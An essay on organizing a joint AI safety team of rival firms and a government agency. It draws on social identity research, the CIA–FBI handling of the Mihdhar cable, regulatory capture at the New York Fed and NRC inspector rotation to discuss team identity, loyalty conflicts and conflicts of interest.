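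In 1993 Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues proposed the common in-group identity model. According to the model, if members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, they should extend this favouritism to the former outsiders. Psychologists call this shift in identity recategorization.

A Firm A engineer with a separate identity sees the others on the joint team as people from Firm B, the agency and the contractor. With a shared identity, the same engineer sees four colleagues on one team. With a dual identity, the engineer feels like a member of the team and still feels like a Firm A engineer. *Bridges or Barriers*, a review of research on multiple identities, illustrates dual identity with the example of people who identify as both Latino and American.

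Shared identity is easy to confuse with trust, which is the expectation that another person will not take advantage of you. Firm A's engineer might trust a scrupulous rival without feeling any bond, or feel close to a rival but not trust them because they gossip. Aligned incentives are distinct from both, and can lead groups to cooperate without feeling like one company. For example, the airlines that pool flight data all lose passengers after a crash.

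People can feel closer to a rival group without cooperating with it more. *Ingroup favoritism in cooperation in a dynamic intergroup context* (Imada, Kopilovitch and Zultan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 49 players from Israel's top women's volleyball league played an investment game before each match. Each player received 120 shekels and decided how much to put into a joint pot with an anonymous partner, knowing only the partner's club. Players put in about 100 shekels with a teammate and about 60 with someone from a rival club. They felt closer to their former clubs than to clubs they had never played for (3.6 versus 2.0 on a seven-point scale), but invested almost the same with both (63 and 62 shekels). An engineer may likewise return to Firm A feeling closer to Firm B's staff but no more willing to help them.

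A 2014 meta-analysis of cooperation experiments found that people cooperate more with their own group by about 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The difference was 0.42 when each person's result depended on the other's choice and 0.19 when it did not. This suggests that people favour their own group partly because they expect its members to cooperate in return. Feeling united may therefore result from cooperation as much as it causes it. Another meta-analysis, of 187 results, found larger effects on cooperation for rewards (0.51) and punishments (0.70). The comparison is rough because the experiments were of different kinds, but a team leader with limited time should probably fix bad incentives before trying to build team spirit.

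### A summer camp and a survival exercise

In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. For the first week they kept the boys in two separate groups. Then they held a tournament with prizes, and the groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Eating and watching films together did not help. Relations improved after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. At the end of the tournament, about 7 percent of the friends the boys named came from the other group. By the end of the camp the share was 36 percent for one group and 23 percent for the other.

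According to Brewer's *Ingroup love or outgroup hate*, Sherif concluded that groups form when people need one another to reach a common goal, and that relations between groups are typically competitive. The camp alone is weak evidence for this, because it had few participants, no comparison group and a staff that wanted a conflict. Gina Perry, who studied Sherif's papers for *The Lost Boys* (2018), describes an earlier attempt in 1953, when the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. The boys would not turn on each other and began to suspect the staff, and Sherif abandoned the study. Competition evidently does not always destroy existing friendships, which is good news for a joint AI safety team because engineers at rival developers have often studied or worked together.

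In a laboratory experiment reported in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) divided 360 students into groups of three and asked each group to rank items salvaged from an imaginary plane crash by their value for survival. Each group then met another under one of three conditions. In the first, members of the two groups sat in alternating seats, chose a joint name, agreed on one ranking and could qualify together for a prize draw. In the second, the groups sat on opposite sides, kept their own names and competed. In the third, all six students worked as individuals.

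The students then rated one another on seven-point scales for qualities such as honesty and cooperativeness. In the competing groups, they rated members of their original group 0.49 points higher on average than the others. In the merged groups the gap was 0.17, mainly because students rated the former outsiders higher. The gap was also smaller, at 0.27, among students who worked as individuals, but mainly because they rated their original partners lower. In merged groups, 44 percent of students said they would want someone from their original three, possibly themselves, as leader in a real emergency, compared with 62 percent in competing groups.

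The merged groups differed from the others in seating, name, task and reward, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. An earlier study by Gaertner and Dovidio varied only the seating. Students in mixed seating felt more like one group and showed less bias when they voted for a leader. But all these groups had existed for less than an hour, and members lost little by giving them up.

### Why members should keep their home identity

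People who care about their original group may resent a merger. In *Subgroup Relations*, Hornsey and Hogg (2000) studied 178 humanities and mathematics-science students at the same university. Bias was lowest when the researchers emphasized both the students' field and their university, and highest when they emphasized only the university. The same pattern appeared with 135 more students. The usual explanation is that people want their group to remain distinct and defend it when someone tries to absorb it.

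*Recategorization and subgroup identification* (Crisp and colleagues, 2006) reports four experiments in which recategorization increased bias only among people who were strongly committed to their original group. Keeping the original groups visible prevented the increase. Engineers who have spent five years at Firm A and own its stock are probably more like these committed members than like the students in the survival exercise, so a leader who tells them to forget whom they work for could make them more guarded.

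The most relevant field study concerns boundary spanners, the people who deal with other groups on behalf of their own. Richter, West and colleagues (2006), in *Boundary spanners' identification, intergroup contact and effective intergroup relations*, examined 53 work groups in five health care organizations. Groups tended to have better relations with other groups when their boundary spanners identified with the whole organization, especially if those boundary spanners also identified strongly with their own group. Evidence that more contact strengthened this pattern was limited. The study supports the idea that a dual identity improves relations, but good relations may instead have made people feel attached to the organization. The groups also shared an employer, whereas staff at Firm A and Firm B do not.

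Contact between organizations can go badly. *From the outside in* describes a sample of 833 Dutch peacekeepers in which those who had contact with other organizations reported more negative relationships with outsiders, including problems over work and culture.

Leaders can describe a joint team in a way that lets members keep identifying with their home organizations. Hogg, van Knippenberg and Rast, in *Intergroup Leadership in Organizations*, recommend an "intergroup relational identity", in which members define themselves partly by how their groups work together. The leader might say "Firm A finds the flaws and Firm B tests the repairs" rather than "we are all one company now". In two experiments in *Battling ingroup bias with effective intergroup leadership*, with 178 and 223 participants, this kind of message reduced bias when it came from a leader who belonged to the other group, especially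 among people strongly attached to their own group.

Recent work has not settled how reliable these effects are. *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls for repeated tests of the contradictory results. Bu (2026) found no consistent evidence over time that identifying with a group changed American adults' policy attitudes. *Social Identity and Preferences*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a failed 2026 attempt to confirm a 2010 study of identity and economic choices. Neither Bu's study nor the failed replication tested cooperation in a working team, but both are reasons not to expect much from identity alone.

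### When every member has another team at home

A multiteam system is a group of teams that each have their own goals but share at least one larger goal. The joint team is the centre of such a system, because the engineers from Firm A and Firm B each have colleagues at their own firm who must make the repair. In *Teams Won't Solve This Problem*, DeChurch and Zaccaro argue that research on single teams is a poor guide to these systems, because the people in them have mixed motives and several layers of identity.

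Mell and colleagues studied 420 people in 21 systems, each made up of four teams of five. Each system had to guide an aid convoy across a map full of threats, and each team began with only about a quarter of the information it needed. The researchers used videos, posters and a banner-making exercise to encourage two teams in each system to identify mainly with their own team and the other two to identify with the whole system.

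Teams whose members identified with their own team volunteered 75 percent of the relevant information to teams that did the same, but only 66 percent to teams that identified with the whole group. They may have seen less need to trade with people who would help them anyway. When both teams identified with the whole group, the receiving team neutralized 63 percent of the threats it could find only with the other team's information, compared with 51 to 54 percent in the other combinations.

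If Firm A's engineer identifies with the joint team and Firm B's does not, Firm A may share more information than it receives, which is awkward between rivals. The team leader should notice who volunteers information and who only receives it, and raise any imbalance before Firm A's managers do.

*Effects of dual identification and interteam conflict on multiteam system performance* (Cuijpers, Uitdewilligen and Günter, 2016) also links identification with the whole group to better results. In its simulation, 67 groups of four students fought fires in two neighbouring villages, with two students responsible for each village. Groups that identified more strongly with the joint fire department saved more land (correlations between 0.27 and 0.35 in the three rounds), partly because their two pairs had fewer conflicts.

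Porck, Matta and colleagues (2019), in *Social Identification in Multiteam Systems*, followed 289 students in 22 multiteam systems (groups of teams working toward a shared goal) through three drone-operation exercises over about four months. On the most complex exercise, systems did better when members identified strongly with their own team and worse when they identified strongly with the whole system. Porck and colleagues think a large system gives people only a vague idea of how to behave, and that coping with this uncertainty tires them. In a laboratory study of 179 people in 20 systems, Davison likewise found that strong attachment to one's own team improved performance at every level.

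Porck's result is less solid than it looks. Neither kind of identity correlated noticeably with performance on its own. The opposite effects appeared only when the analysis included both kinds, which were strongly correlated with each other. Each system also did the complex exercise only once, and always last. As Porck and colleagues point out, the teams were not competitors, so members could be loyal to their own team without wanting another to lose.

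Size may explain some of the disagreement. Porck's systems had about 13 people each, in specialized roles, and Cuijpers and colleagues' had four, like the hypothetical joint team. Four people can probably share a strong identity without much confusion about what it requires. A programme with 60 people from ten companies might do better relying on strong small teams and a few good coordinators.

### What Hackman learned from intelligence analysts

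J. Richard Hackman, a Harvard psychologist, spent years studying teams in US intelligence agencies. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), one of his projects, which the researchers nicknamed "Group Brain", included neuroscientists as well as psychologists. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Hackman names six conditions for a good team: a real team, a compelling purpose, the right people, clear norms of conduct, support from the organization and well-timed coaching. He does not list affection between members. Nextgov's *4 ingredients of successful teams* (2011) reports that he also found feel-good team-building exercises generally have little effect on performance.

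In an experiment that Anita Woolley, Richard Hackman and colleagues published in 2008, teams analysed evidence about a simulated terrorist plot. Having the right experts helped only if the team also planned how to combine what its members knew. Without such planning, teams with experts did worse than teams without them. The joint AI safety team should therefore spend its first morning listing what kinds of question each member can answer, and which answers need permission from the member's home organisation.

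Stereotypes can also waste expertise. In an example from *Teams in Intelligence*, the first part of the book, one team plans an attack and another tries to stop it. Hackman lists stereotypes among the reasons for failure. Similarly, Firm A's engineer might assume that a government analyst cannot understand model training, and so never explain the part of the flaw that the analyst would have recognized.

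### Choices for a joint AI safety team

A team's sponsors can influence identity in several ways, but research supports some of them much better than others.

| Choice | Support | For the hypothetical team |
|---|---|---|
| Common task | Experiments, with some field support | Design a test that needs something from all four members |
| Co-location | Experiments on seating; mixed field results | Use one room and mix the seats |
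| Joint name | Experiments, but its effect seems to fade | Choose one, but keep employers' names in use |
| Equal status | Studies of contact between groups, which rarely isolate it | Take turns leading meetings |
| Length of posting | Mostly practice | Keep the same four people for all three months |
| Joint appraisal | Practice only | Send all four employers the same assessment of the team's work |

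Giving every member part of a common task deserves the most effort, because a joint name will not make someone with nothing to do feel part of the team. For example, Firm A's engineer could supply the kind of input that triggers a flaw, a contractor's tester could run it, Firm B's engineer could search the training records, and an analyst could say which version of the test is most urgent.

Cuijpers and colleagues gave their students names, coloured vests and stories about past successes. These raised identification with the joint department at first, but the effect had disappeared by the next measurement. Even so, average identification with the department rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale between the first and second rounds, probably because the students had fought fires together by then.

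Sharing a room makes quick questions easier, but some agencies in US fusion centers shared an office and still withheld data. The seating experiments suggest at least mixing government and company staff around the table.

The evidence on equal status comes mainly from research on prejudice. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of contact between groups and found that more contact went with less prejudice, with an average correlation of about −0.21. The relationship was stronger, about −0.29, in programmes designed to provide equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from authorities. Those conditions usually came together, so it is not known how much equal status contributed. It is still easy to provide. For example, members can take turns leading meetings even if the contractor's team leader directs the work.

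Hackman cites a figure from aviation that is relevant to how long postings should last. According to Nextgov, 73 percent of the airline incidents in one set of official records happened on a crew's first day of flying together. Airlines change crews often, so many flights take place on a first day, and the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all flights that do. It is still some evidence that replacing an engineer halfway through would hurt the team's work. SEMATECH used two-year postings, but no experiment shows whether three months is too short.

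The case for joint appraisal also rests on existing practice, such as the joint duty system for US intelligence officers. The 1989 experiment, in which merged groups could win a prize together, is encouraging, but a chance to win $10 is weak evidence of how career incentives would affect engineers. A joint assessment should cover what the team achieved and how well members kept its rules.

### A team that is too close

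Suppose this advice works too well, and by the tenth week the joint team's members eat lunch together every day and trust one another completely. Firm A's engineer wants to show why the flaw appears late in training and opens the full plan for an unreleased model, because asking Firm B's engineer to look away would feel insulting. The agency's analyst, who may not reveal what the foreign service is doing, gives away the right test by smiling when someone suggests it. The team is proud of its openness, but Firm A has lost a trade secret and the agency may have exposed a source.

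The team then celebrates because the repaired model has passed its test. Firm B's engineer notices that the test used only inputs that Firm A had supplied, so the model might still fail on others. The engineer would have said so immediately in the second week, but by the tenth it seems unkind to spoil a friend's success. The engineer says nothing, and both firms release models that are still unsafe.

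Psychologists call this second failure groupthink, a risk that Hackman also mentions in *Collaborative Intelligence*. The members might have avoided both mistakes if their bond had been weaker, but without any bond the contractor's tester might never have mentioned the strange result from Firm B's model. No study shows how much unity is best for a team of competitors, partly because almost none of the participants in these experiments had valuable secrets to protect.

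A dual identity offers some protection. An engineer who still thinks like a Firm B employee has good reason to ask whether the repair will work on Firm B's model. This kind of disagreement is valuable because it is sincere. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate.

The leader can also make discretion part of the team's identity. If everyone agrees on the first day that good members refuse improper questions and never take a refusal personally, Firm A's engineer can decline to share the training plan without seeming disloyal. Before the team announces a repair, someone who has not worked with the team should test the model on new inputs. If nobody refuses a request or challenges a result for a month, the leader should check the access records and ask each member privately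 what they have stopped saying.

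## Loyalty conflicts in mixed teams

A team member has a loyalty conflict when their duties to their home organization and to the joint team require incompatible acts. This can happen even to an honest person with clear instructions. For example, an engineer from Firm B may have promised to keep the team's findings secret but also have a duty to warn Firm B, and cannot do both. A member who has gone quiet may have a loyalty conflict caused by orders from home that they cannot mention, or may be too fond of the team to object.

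### Problems that look like disloyalty

Managers can easily confuse a loyalty conflict with four other problems and then choose a remedy that does nothing for it.

| Problem | Example on the hypothetical team | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty conflict | Firm B's engineer must keep a finding secret and must warn Firm B about it | Decide in advance which duty comes first |
| Conflict of interest | Firm A's researcher owns Firm A stock and helps judge how serious its flaw is | Sell the stock, or let someone else judge |
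| Ambiguous instructions | Nobody has told the agency's analyst whether to look out for news the firms could use | Write down what the job includes |
| Regulatory capture | An evaluator embedded at Firm A starts making excuses for it | Bring in someone who has not worked there |
| Insider threat | A member copies Firm B's training records to sell them | Limit access and log it |

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the organization it oversees. This can happen so gradually that the overseer never notices, so there is little point in asking evaluators to report their own capture. An insider threat is someone who misuses legitimate access. A leader who treats an engineer torn between loyalties as a potential insider threat will probably add more monitoring, and the engineer will then stop asking for advice.

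### The message that never left the CIA

The FBI began posting staff to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center in 1996, and by January 2000 four of them worked in the center's Osama bin Laden unit. They could read the CIA's internal cables at their desks but needed the CIA's permission to pass anything to the FBI, even by phone. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) uses computer records and interviews to reconstruct what followed, and gives most of the staff false first names.

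On January 5, 2000, an FBI agent called Dwight in the review learned from the cables that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member on his way to a meeting in Malaysia, had a multiple-entry U.S. visa. Mihdhar had named New York as his destination. At about 9:30 a.m., Dwight began a message to FBI headquarters and the bureau's New York office. At about 4 p.m., a CIA desk officer added a note to hold it for now, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. About a week later Dwight emailed the deputy chief, "Is this a no go or should I remake it in some way." The CIA could find no reply, and the message was still a draft in mid-February.

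In March the CIA learned that one of Mihdhar's companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles in January. Mihdhar had been on the same flight, though nobody in US intelligence realized it until August 2001. The FBI learned of the visa and the travel only that month, and it was still looking for the two men on September 11, when they helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

Dwight had a duty to tell the FBI that a suspected terrorist could enter the country, but he also had to follow the CIA's rule on releasing information. He tried the approved route and apparently gave up when it failed. The inspector general held the CIA mainly responsible but thought Dwight should have gone to another supervisor. One available supervisor was a second deputy chief in the unit, an FBI man called Eric in the review, who had authority to release such messages and had opened the draft about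 two hours after Dwight began it. Eric left the unit later that month, and the FBI did not replace him until July.

Dwight, Eric, the first deputy chief and the desk officer all told investigators that they remembered nothing about the message. About three hours after adding the note, the desk officer had written in another cable that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. She could not recall who had told her so, and the Justice Department's investigators found nothing to confirm it. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) neither confirms nor rules out that the FBI received the information. According to the CIA's reviewers, the draft apparently stalled because it was in the wrong format or needed editing.

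Two of the FBI agents later gave a different account. In DNAinfo's *FBI Agent Still Plagued by Guilt Because He Couldn't Stop 9/11* (2016), Mark Rossini recalled that CIA officials had ordered him and a colleague not to tell the FBI, saying that the meeting was not the FBI's concern and that the next attack would come in Southeast Asia. The colleague was Doug Miller, who wrote the draft, according to a Newsweek article reposted by TRANSCEND Media Service. Both men had told the story in a 2009 television documentary. According to Business Insider's *A Former FBI Special Agent Says The CIA Kept Him From Helping*, Rossini said the two had kept quiet with congressional investigators on CIA officers' instructions. He regretted not having gone to FBI headquarters in 2000.

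The records show that someone stopped the message, as Rossini said, but not why. Dwight's offer to "remake" it fits the explanation about editing, and a note to hold it "for now" would fit either version. Rossini's account would explain why nobody remembered anything, but it rests on what he said years later. Whatever the reason, the deputy chief could hold the message indefinitely without explaining the decision to anyone outside the unit.

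The instructions for the postings were also ambiguous. The written agreements between the two agencies covered matters such as leave, travel and medical care, but not what the FBI staff were supposed to do. The agent from New York considered himself his office's "eyes and ears", yet he opened only cables whose subject lines looked interesting. Some CIA colleagues called him a mole. In New York, a CIA officer posted to the FBI's terrorism task force printed useful reports and left them in a secure room for agents to read, while the agents assumed he was alerting them to everything important.

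A proper job description would have prevented much of this confusion, but it would not have helped Dwight, who knew the rule and followed it. No one can say that his message would have stopped the attacks. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no "silver bullet", and 50 to 60 people had read at least one of the six cables about the two men's travel.

### Cities that called their officers home

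Dwight had to handle his conflict mostly alone. A city can settle such a conflict for its police officers by withdrawing them from a federal task force. Federal deputation is useful when a suspect crosses a state line, but some local limits on officers exist to protect residents from the police.

Oregon law forbids police to collect information about people's political or religious views unless it relates to a criminal investigation. The FBI can start looking into someone on weaker grounds. A Portland detective on the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force could therefore receive an instruction that was proper for a federal agent but illegal for a Portland officer. The city first left the task force in 2005, after the FBI refused to give the mayor the same clearance as the officers the mayor oversaw. Portland rejoined in 2015. In February 2019 its council voted to leave again, two years after San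 Francisco left, according to Willamette Week's *Portland Leaves the Joint Terrorism Task Force Again* (2019).

Oregon's chief federal prosecutor, Billy Williams, called the decision "a mistake that defies logic" and pointed to the task force's successes, Police Magazine reported. But Portland kept helping the FBI. The City of Portland's *Parameters of Cooperation Between Portland Police Bureau and Federal Bureau of Investigation* allows its police to work with federal agents on specific threats. This protects officers from improper orders and still covers most emergencies that somebody has already recognized. The city gave up the chance that a detective on the task force would notice something nobody had thought to ask about. That chance is hard to value, especially when few officers are involved. San Francisco had only two full-time officers on its task force, according to Police Magazine's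 *San Francisco PD to Suspend Collaboration With FBI Counterterrorism Program* (2017).

Atlanta required its police officers to wear body cameras, but federal agencies did not allow cameras on their task forces. In January 2019, an Atlanta officer working with an FBI task force shot and killed an unarmed man, Jimmy Atchison, and no camera recorded it. Atlanta pulled its officers out of federal task forces that year. In October 2020, the Justice Department began allowing local officers to wear cameras during planned arrests and searches. Other cities had also objected, so the change was not due to Atlanta alone, but a home organization that is willing to leave can sometimes get the host to change its rules.

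A city can also forbid one kind of work and continue with the rest. In June 2026 the council in Trenton, New Jersey, voted to bar the city's police from helping with civil immigration enforcement (WHYY, *Trenton City Council votes to prevent its police department from assisting ICE*, 2026). The ordinance, which still needed the mayor's decision when WHYY reported on it, would let police continue to take part in other joint operations and act on warrants signed by a judge, which an officer can check on the spot by looking at the warrant.

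Firm A and Firm B need a similarly simple way to take their engineers off a single task. If either firm's engineers left altogether, the hypothetical team would lose a quarter of its members and most of its knowledge of that firm's model.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Examiners stationed inside a bank can see problems early, but they may also grow too close to it. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate that the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited him in 2009, after the financial crisis, to study how the New York Fed dealt with risks to the whole banking system (Beim, 2014).

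Beim found that examiners at the New York Fed were afraid to speak up and that managers weakened findings through layers of review, according to a ProPublica investigation reposted by Common Dreams as *Inside New York Fed* (2014). Several people he interviewed thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one supervisor told him. Senior officers there asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

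Two years after the Beim report, the New York Fed hired a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss disagreed, pointing out that the bank had a policy on its website. The New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She sued, claiming that she had lost her job for working as Beim recommended, according to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014). Journalists who obtained her secret recordings of meetings argued that the New York Fed's culture had not changed, which it strongly denied. A senator complained at a hearing that it seemed to be "back to business as usual" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*).

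Beim's findings are the better evidence of capture, because the New York Fed commissioned the study and its own staff described the problem. Segarra's case is harder to judge, because a new examiner who disagrees with an experienced boss may have seen something the boss no longer notices, or may be wrong. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she or her boss was right about Goldman.

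The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant and tries to prevent capture by moving them. For many years, inspectors could stay at a plant for at most seven years. In September 2025, the commissioners raised the limit to ten years because the agency was having trouble filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Hanson (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, blamed part of the trouble on making inspectors move so often. NRC (1997) had already reported that inspectors were less experienced than in the past and that their departure rate had risen for four years in a row.

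The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets out the rules for inspectors at sites that handle the most sensitive nuclear fuel. A promotion does not restart the ten-year limit on an inspector's time at one site, and inspectors should not normally return to a site they have left. They must also spend at least one week a year inspecting somewhere else, which takes little time and reminds them what is normal at other sites.

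If capture can set in within three weeks, a ten-year limit will do little to prevent it. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not objectivity. Rotation also would not have helped Segarra, because she had only just arrived at Goldman and her dispute was with her own boss.

AI assessors could rotate evaluators more often than the NRC rotates its inspectors, because most American frontier developers have offices in the same area and evaluators would not have to move. Assessors would lose some expertise with each rotation, since it takes months to learn how a developer's internal systems work. Sending evaluators to inspect a rival for a week each year would worry both companies. An assessor could get much the same benefit by asking a colleague who has never worked at the developer to challenge the evaluator's draft findings, using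 only the evidence in that developer's file.

### A home firm in danger

When the team confirms that Firm B's model has the flaw, Firm B's engineer is in much the same position as Dwight. The engineer has promised the team not to pass on its findings without approval. But the engineer works for Firm B, whose users are at risk until it repairs the model.

The duty to warn should prevail, but the warning should tell Firm B only that its model has the flaw and how to test for it. Firm A's training methods should stay secret. The team leader should have a few hours to check the wording but should not be able to delay the warning indefinitely.

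The engineer's agreement may already allow a warning of immediate danger, but only the agency's analyst knows how urgent this danger is. The team should therefore let the analyst mark any finding as urgent without giving a reason.

Firm A can reasonably object that it would be foolish to share anything again if a rival's employee can decide when to break a confidence. The four organizations can largely meet this objection by agreeing on the text of a minimum warning before anyone opens a file, so that Firm A knows the most it could lose. The agency might also object that a sudden repair would expose its source. That could justify a delay of a day or so while the agency protects the source, but hardly a month.

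In the reverse case, Firm B's engineer might discover the flaw in Firm B's own records a week before a product launch, and a manager might order the engineer not to tell the team. Firm B has agreed to answer the team's questions, so the engineer should answer them truthfully. If the firm no longer wants to cooperate, its managers should say so rather than make the engineer lie.

### An evaluator who wants a job

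Suppose an evaluator embedded at Firm A likes the people there and hopes to join them next year. The evaluator owes an honest judgement to the assessor and to the public, who will rely on the report. The evaluator also owes Firm A fair treatment and confidentiality, but no favours. Because the hope of a job is a private interest rather than a duty, this is a conflict of interest, and the duty to report honestly clearly comes first.

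It is hard to decide when an evaluator has to step aside. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do would consider working for a developer. Excluding everyone who had ever thought about it might leave the assessor with nobody, and would punish people for admitting their interest.

This objection rules out a test based on what people hope for, so the assessor should ask about actions instead. An evaluator who applies for a job at Firm A, answers its recruiter or discusses future work there should tell the assessor that day and stop evaluating the firm. Firm A should promise to report any approach its staff make to an evaluator. Someone else should then review the evaluator's recent findings, including any decision to leave a problem out.

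A job offer does not always make an overseer lenient. In 2014 the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more people moved from American bank regulators to private employers when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks may value people who know strict rules well, although it does not show how any particular examiner behaved. An ambitious evaluator might exaggerate a flaw to look clever, so the second reviewer should check for exaggeration too.

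### An order to keep quiet

In the hardest case, the team finds that the flaw also affects a third developer's model, which millions of people use. The agency orders everyone to say nothing for 60 days because a warning could expose an informer. The analyst has a legal duty to protect the informer. The company engineers have promised confidentiality, but they also have a duty to their own users and some responsibility toward the third developer's users.

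Which loyalty should prevail depends partly on how the members learned of the danger. If the engineers found it through their own tests, the discovery is not normally classified. They should then repair their own models and warn the third developer privately, without mentioning the foreign service. They can reasonably delay publication, but any promise to stay silent should end on a fixed date unless someone outside the agency's operation agrees to extend it.

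A member who knows of the danger only from classified briefings should not tell the public or an uncleared colleague. The member should press the agency to release a sentence about it that is safe to publish, or to use its emergency power to disclose. If the agency refuses, the member can go to its inspector general or, through the legal procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. Protecting the public matters more than sparing the agency inconvenience, but someone who has seen only part of the evidence is badly placed to decide alone that a leak would save lives.

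The agency can argue that even a private warning is too dangerous because the informer may be about to reveal a much larger attack. The engineers cannot weigh that risk because they know nothing about it. The argument will sometimes be true, but an agency can make it in every case, and nobody outside can tell when it is exaggerating. A cleared reviewer who does not run the informer should therefore hear both sides within a day or two.

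No agreement can solve the case where the reviewer wrongly upholds the order and people may be hurt while the cleared member keeps quiet. Some would say the member then has a moral duty to speak out. The team's rules cannot protect anyone who does, and members should know this before they accept a clearance.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

Teams should start by ranking their duties in writing, since this is the easiest remedy. A workable order would put legal duties first, including secrecy laws and compulsory reports, followed by warning people at risk, the team's confidentiality, and finally instructions from each member's home organization. With such a list, Firm B's engineer would have an answer in minutes. The list is less useful when two duties have the same rank, as when one law requires a report and another forbids revealing what is in it. It also doesn't help people who don't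 notice that they have a choice to make. Several of the FBI staff at the CIA had opened the cables about Mihdhar's visa, but they later said they often only skimmed such material.

Disputes that the list cannot settle need an outside person with technical knowledge, a clearance and no financial tie to any of the four organizations. In August 2001, an FBI agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search for Mihdhar. FBI headquarters refused because staff there believed the rules separating criminal from intelligence work forbade it. The agent warned in an email that people would die. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later concluded that he could legally have taken part in an interview with Mihdhar, and an independent lawyer might have told him so on the day headquarters refused.

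However, an outside decision-maker cannot help with a dispute that never reaches them. Dwight sent one email and got no answer. The team should set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, after which any unanswered request to share a warning goes to the outside person automatically, so that the member does not have to accuse a boss.

Recusal works well when a qualified replacement is available. The CIA's inspector general stepped aside from parts of the September 11 review because of a conflict of interest, and his deputies took part in those decisions instead. The hypothetical team has only one person from each organization. If Firm B's engineer withdrew whenever Firm B's interests were at stake, the team would lose that engineer when it had questions about Firm B's model.

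Cooling-off periods restrict where evaluators can work next. US law, for example, makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. This removes the most obvious reward for leniency, but examiners can still try to please a bank that might hire them later, and they can keep useful friends at their old agency. In 2014, a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman obtained confidential documents from a friend still at the Fed. An AI assessor would also face a legal obstacle, because California generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs. The assessor may have to restrict which projects a former evaluator works on, or ask legislators for a rule like the one for banks.

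Protected reporting means that an employer may not punish someone for raising a concern through an approved channel. The protection is often narrower than people expect. The judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the bank whistleblower statute did not cover her complaint that Goldman had ignored federal guidance, which was not a law or regulation. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who work on the most serious risks. It may not protect an outside evaluator, who is not the developer's employee, and it is uncertain whether it protects a researcher on loan to a contractor. The four organizations should therefore promise in their agreement not to punish any member for a good-faith report, whoever employs that member. They should also name a person who must answer the report, because Dwight's problem, as far as the records show, was getting no answer rather than being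 punished.
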